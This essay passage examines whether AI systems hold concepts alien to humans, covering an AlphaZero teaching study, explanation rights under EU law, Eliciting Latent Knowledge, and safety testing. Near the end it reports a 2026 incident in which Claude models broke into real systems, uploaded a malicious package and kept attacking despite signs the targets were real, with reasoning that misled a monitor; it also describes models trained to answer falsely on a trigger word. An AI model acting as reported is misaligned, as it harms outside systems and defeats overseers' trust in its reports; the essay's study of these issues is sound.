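Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations in the preferred continuation and in a worse one. The product v · z is larger when the activations point more in the direction of v, so the inequality means that the preferred plan contains more of whatever v represents. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that met these conditions, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This tends to set most entries to zero and remove irrelevant information. They then looked for other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's plan from worse ones, and used these as examples of the concept.

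The researchers kept only concepts that seemed teachable and new. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could bring it to a level that otherwise took at least 10,000 rounds of training by self-play.

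The novelty test compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations on as many positions from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games.

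The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

A human may already have thought of a concept that passes the novelty test, because the test compares games rather than thoughts. Grandmasters may have considered a plan and avoided it because it was too hard to calculate in the time available. Schut and colleagues observe that people often choose safer or simpler moves, which AlphaZero has no reason to do.

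Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

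| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because it is so small. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's play may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think such experienced players would be less susceptible to this, but it remains possible. When they trained the artificial student, they compared training on the concept's examples with training on random positions. A similar comparison could be made with people by giving some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated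 puzzles and then testing everyone on the same concept.

### A concept, a substitute or a skill

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pushed pawn weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces several moves later. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the pawn would also serve as a "hook" for White's attack. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying, and two of four afterwards.

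He might have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a nearby human one such as "provoke a weakness before regrouping", or he might have learned only to reconsider odd-looking moves. Any of these could help him solve two more puzzles. To tell them apart, researchers would need positions where the explanations predict different moves. One such position would have an odd-looking bishop attack available, but AlphaZero's vector would indicate that the concept is absent. A player who simply favoured odd moves would attack there, unlike one who had learned the concept.

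Applying a concept to new cases is a large part of having it, so improved play is some evidence of understanding. The evidence is stronger when players can also explain why a move works and why a similar one fails. The grandmaster's comments on the bishop move partly meet this standard, but he explained the move with familiar ideas about pawns and attacks. Schut and colleagues say that the concept combines familiar elements in ways that surprised the players. This suggests that the concept is an unfamiliar combination of human ones, though they warn that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound like existing ones.

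*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a concept that a grandmaster seems not to have learned. It involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. Before any teaching, he found AlphaZero's first move but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan. After the teaching, he rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because he thought Black could keep the extra pawn. If the researchers had tested only his first answer, they would have credited him with a concept that he didn't have. Researchers could also overlook a concept that a player had learned, since grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

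The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the teachability test removed those that the artificial student couldn't learn from examples. These probably include the hardest concepts, and no grandmaster saw them. But the 97.6% figure doesn't measure how many concepts the student failed to learn. Schut and colleagues link it to their rule for choosing a student that didn't already know the concept, so it may include many that were too easy. The student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, may also find different things difficult than a human expert would. Researchers could learn more by giving grandmasters puzzles based on some of the concepts that the student failed to learn.

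## What alien content would mean for explanations, instructions and trust

The grandmasters had time to study AlphaZero's moves, but most people who depend on a machine's output will never study its concepts, and many engineers see no need for them to. Cappelen and Dever met this attitude among people who build AI systems for large companies, who were friendly but treated philosophy as lunchtime entertainment. *Making AI Intelligible* gives the attitude to a character called Alfred, who wants to lower his programs' error rates and doesn't care whether a program that flags malignant moles is "really" about moles.

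### When a track record is enough

Alfred begins by claiming that only people mean things. When SkinVision, a program that assesses photographs of moles, prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", he thinks the doctor who passes this on, or perhaps the programmer who chose the words, is telling the patient something, but the program isn't. Cappelen and Dever then imagine a perverse programmer who makes the same calculation print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If the output means whatever the programmer wants, SkinVision is now very bad legal software. Alfred finds this absurd, because the program was trained only on moles. But then its training helps determine what the output is about, whatever the programmer wants.

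He falls back on the idea that outputs only prompt people to act. A detector beeps, and the driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian. Once engineers build the detector into a self-driving car, the beep doesn't have to mean anything to anyone. Cappelen and Dever reply that the passenger still has to tell the car where to go. They add that we could also treat people as obstacles to steer around, without crediting them with beliefs or plans, but that we would lose something.

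Alfred is right that some uses of SmartCredit need no theory of what its scores mean. A bank that only wants to lose less money can rank applicants by score and count how many of them default. It has to know what a default is, but not what the scores mean. If the scores tracked an alien property that predicted defaults better than any human concept, the bank would welcome them.

A language model's sentences are harder to treat this way. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe to take with grapefruit juice may get a sentence that the model has never written before, so that sentence has no track record. The model's answers in general have one, but it depends on an interpretation, because people compiled it by reading the answers as English and checking whether what they read was true. A good record is also evidence for that interpretation, since answers that meant something quite different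 would rarely come out true when read as English. The person asking also has to rely on what the sentence means to decide whether to take the medicine with the juice.

A track record is also a poor answer to someone harmed by a decision. Cappelen and Dever mention Eric Loomis, whom an American judge sentenced to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk to reoffend. Even if COMPAS were right about most defendants, Loomis could reasonably ask what his rating showed about him.

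### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie asks her bank a similar question. SmartCredit has given her a score of 550, too low for a mortgage. The bank shows her the 100,000 or so numbers that describe her and lets her watch the calculation. She points to one artificial neuron, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means about her, but the bank can't tell her.

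The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in Lucie's position some rights. A company that makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision was necessary for a contract or relied on the person's consent, they can also give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

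The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but in 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't enable her to understand her score. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

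According to the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. By this standard, Lucie's bank has explained nothing by showing her the calculation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

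These requirements would be hard to meet if a decision depended on a concept that nobody could put into words. As a simple case, suppose that a network compares the number of times a customer has moved house, a, with the number of times she has changed jobs, j, and refuses her if

|a − j| ≥ 3.

A customer with four moves and one change of job has a difference of 3, so the network refuses her. The company can truthfully tell her that with one fewer move she would have got the contract. She can use this information, for instance to point out that the company has counted one of her moves twice. But she would be wrong to conclude that moving house always counts against people. The network would also refuse a customer with one move and four changes of job, and one more move would have got him the contract.

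The company can state a rule that uses only two numbers. Suppose instead that the rule combines forty numbers in a way that matches no human concept. The company could still tell each customer which changes would have altered her result, and those statements would be true whatever concept the network used. The Court suggests giving this kind of information, so a company could probably meet much of its duty without naming the concept. It is less clear that a list of such changes would describe the "principles" behind the decision.

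A company that does name a reason may get it wrong. Suppose it tells refused customers that their lives are too unstable, because instability is the nearest human concept to what the network's output means. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. If the match holds for nine refused customers out of ten, the tenth gets a false explanation. She may spend months proving that her life is settled, and the network will refuse her again.

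Cappelen and Dever point out that most work on explainable AI assumes that a system's outputs have human contents, and they think explanation becomes even harder without that assumption. But CK would be no better off with a rule made entirely of familiar parts if it were too long for anyone to follow. An alien concept might help her in one respect. The phone company refused her because it thought her credit standing was insufficient, so if the score measured something else, she could contest the decision on that ground.

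Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which takes effect in stages, provides for a related right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect people. The organisation using the system would have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank could explain that it rejects everyone who scores below 600 without knowing what concept produced the score, so this duty may be easier to meet than a duty to explain the score itself.

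### Giving a rule to a system without the concept

Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem for instructions with a rule adapted from Isaac Asimov's science fiction: no AI system may injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. They argue that people can't give this rule to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. They conclude that anyone who wants to align AI systems' goals with human goals must first settle whether the systems have alien contents.

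That conclusion seems too strong. A guard on a saw prevents injuries although the saw has no concepts, and engineers can likewise limit the force of a robot's arm. But these measures deal only with dangers that the engineers anticipated, and a general rule against harm is meant to cover the others.

Cappelen and Dever's remedy is to look for an alien concept that is suitably related to harm. They propose checking whether facts about human flourishing determine the concept's content. They also suggest considering what people use the distinction between flourishing and other lives for, presumably to look for an alien concept with a similar use.

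A hospital planning system might develop a concept, K, from years of patient records. K would apply to whatever leads to a bad entry in a record, and the system would have no concept of harm.

| Event | Does it harm the patient? | Is it K? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient falls and breaks her hip, and a nurse records it | yes | yes |
| A patient lies in pain all night, and nobody records it | yes | no |
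| A clerk enters an infection in the wrong patient's record | no | yes |

K does well on the question about flourishing, because most of the facts that shaped it concern injuries, infections and deaths. But a system instructed to prevent K could obey by making it harder for nurses to record anything. This problem shows up in the question about use, because people use the concept of harm to decide when to stop a treatment, whom to help first and when to apologise. The system uses K to forecast how many beds the hospital will need, and pain that nobody records hardly matters for that. Cappelen and Dever don't say how close the match would have to be before people could rely on it.

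Language models differ because their training text is full of the word "harm". If words keep their meanings when models use them, a model can repeat Asimov's rule and mean what he meant. But the internal state that guides its actions may not track harm. Even if it does, the model may disobey the rule, just as a burglar can understand the law against theft and still steal.

AI safety researchers have studied a related problem called ontology identification. A model's ontology consists of the kinds of things and properties it uses to represent the world. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show. People train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still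 there?"

The reporter could learn either of two functions:

- D(s) is the correct answer, according to what the predictor's state implies about the vault.
- H(s) is the answer that a person would give after watching the video.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and in those cases D and H agree. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, D gives "no" and H gives "yes". So a reporter can answer every training question correctly and still give only the answers people would have believed anyway. Christiano and his co-authors considered several ways to make training favour D, such as penalising complicated reporters, and described how each could fail.

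The problem gets worse if the predictor's ontology doesn't include diamonds. If one of its states represents the diamond, D only has to find that state. If the predictor tracks only atoms, or quantities that people have no words for, D has to work out from these whether there is a diamond. D may then be a much more complicated function than H, and a penalty on complicated reporters could wrongly favour H.

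In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested part of this idea by training language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers could usually still recover the right answer from the models' activations. This is encouraging, but the models and the researchers already shared the concepts that the questions relied on, such as addition. A model that lacked the researchers' concept would be a much harder test.

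### Dangers that nobody has named

Safety tests also begin with human concepts. Researchers choose something they worry about, such as deception, power seeking or sabotage, write scenarios that might provoke it, and decide what behaviour counts as an example. Pierucci and colleagues argue that any list of these worries may be incomplete. An agent's actions might depend on an internal distinction that combines how closely people are watching it, which tools it has and how uncertain it is, and that matches no human motive. Testers could then describe each of its actions correctly and still fail to predict the next one.

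They suggest keeping the familiar tests and also looking for internal structures that predict a model's actions, even before anyone can say what those structures represent. Some safeguards work even if no one can name the cause of a model's action. If engineers cut off an agent's internet connection, it can't attack an outside computer, whatever concept lies behind the attempt. But someone has to think of the danger before building the safeguard.

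People can overlook dangers that are easy to describe. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits, a scenario that any tester could have understood but nobody had thought of.

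The investigation also led Anthropic to change its mind about what one of the models had believed. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software for the programming language Python, and 15 systems had installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In its first account, in July, Anthropic took these statements as evidence that the model had attacked real targets by mistake. In the later account, Anthropic concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

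Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on with the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed other copies of the model individual pieces of the original evidence without the earlier part of the exercise, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Studies of its activations gave weak evidence that it sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state indicated.

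Neither Pierucci and colleagues' argument nor these incidents show that any model has alien content, and Pierucci and colleagues say so about the Claude case. People with ordinary concepts also misread evidence, convince themselves that a tempting plan is harmless, and give reasons that aren't their real ones. The model's claims about a simulation seem to have misled readers because they had their ordinary meaning. Anthropic later tested an automatic monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim that nothing was real. Such a monitor would have even less evidence to use if a model's reasoning drifted away from readable English.

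### Learning from a sentence one has misunderstood

People most often use language models to find things out. If the models' sentences had alien contents, people might still form true beliefs by reading them, but it isn't obvious whether those beliefs would be knowledge.

The philosopher Brian Loar described a human case of this in 1976. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. That man is now being interviewed on television, but neither recognises him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker" about the man on the screen, and Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones now believes something true about the right man, but only by luck, and he has misunderstood Smith.

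Suppose again that a doctor reads the data-mining system's label "F" as "infection", which fits 95 of the label's 100 cases. If she has checked earlier patients, she can treat the label as a sign of infection, as she would treat a rash as a sign of measles. She then has good evidence about each new patient whatever "F" means, which would satisfy Alfred.

If she has checked nothing and takes the label to mean infection, she is closer to Jones. In a town where only 40 of the 100 patients with the label had the infection, she would make 60 mistakes with the same confidence as before, while the system would still be right about F every time. Whether her 95 true beliefs in the first town were knowledge depends on what knowledge requires. Some philosophers think a reliable connection is enough, even if the believer is unaware of it. They could say she knew, provided that F and the infection went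 together in that town for some stable reason. Others think she needs a reason to trust the connection, or that she must understand the sentence to learn from it as testimony, and on either view she didn't know.

Users may not notice which of these positions they are in, because they are inclined to trust fluent text as they would a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing the text comes from a computer may not prevent it. They also think ordinary grammar can encourage it, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. The impression of a familiar mind would be just as strong if the sentence had alien content, so that impression is not evidence of what the sentence means.

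A user is far more likely to encounter a false sentence with its ordinary English meaning than a sentence that means something else. Checking the facts helps with both problems, because a sentence that meant something else would often be false when read as English.

### What a careful user can check

To test whether an output means anything, a user can ask what would make it wrong and whether anyone would correct it. She can also add a "not" to her question, or change a name in it, and see whether the answer changes to fit. These tests won't convince someone who thinks meaning requires intentions, but he can still treat the output as an instrument reading if the model has a track record on the question at hand.

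A user can test whether a system's label or sentence has its ordinary English meaning by looking at cases where that meaning and a likely rival would apply differently. For SmartCredit, these are the safe borrowers who speculate in bitcoin. It is better to choose such cases deliberately, since even tens of thousands of random ones may contain hardly any. The user can also ask what data the developers used to train the system and whether they have since retrained it for a different goal. With a language model, the user can ask for the same claim in other words, have the model apply it to a new example, and check both answers against an independent source. If all the results fit the English meaning, the user has little reason to suspect an unfamiliar one.

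A user can do much less about the internal state behind the sentence. The model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence, as Anthropic found. Developers can get better evidence by intervening on the state itself, so she can ask whether they have done this and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it. If nobody has, she can still limit what the system can do, for instance by requiring her approval before it sends a payment.
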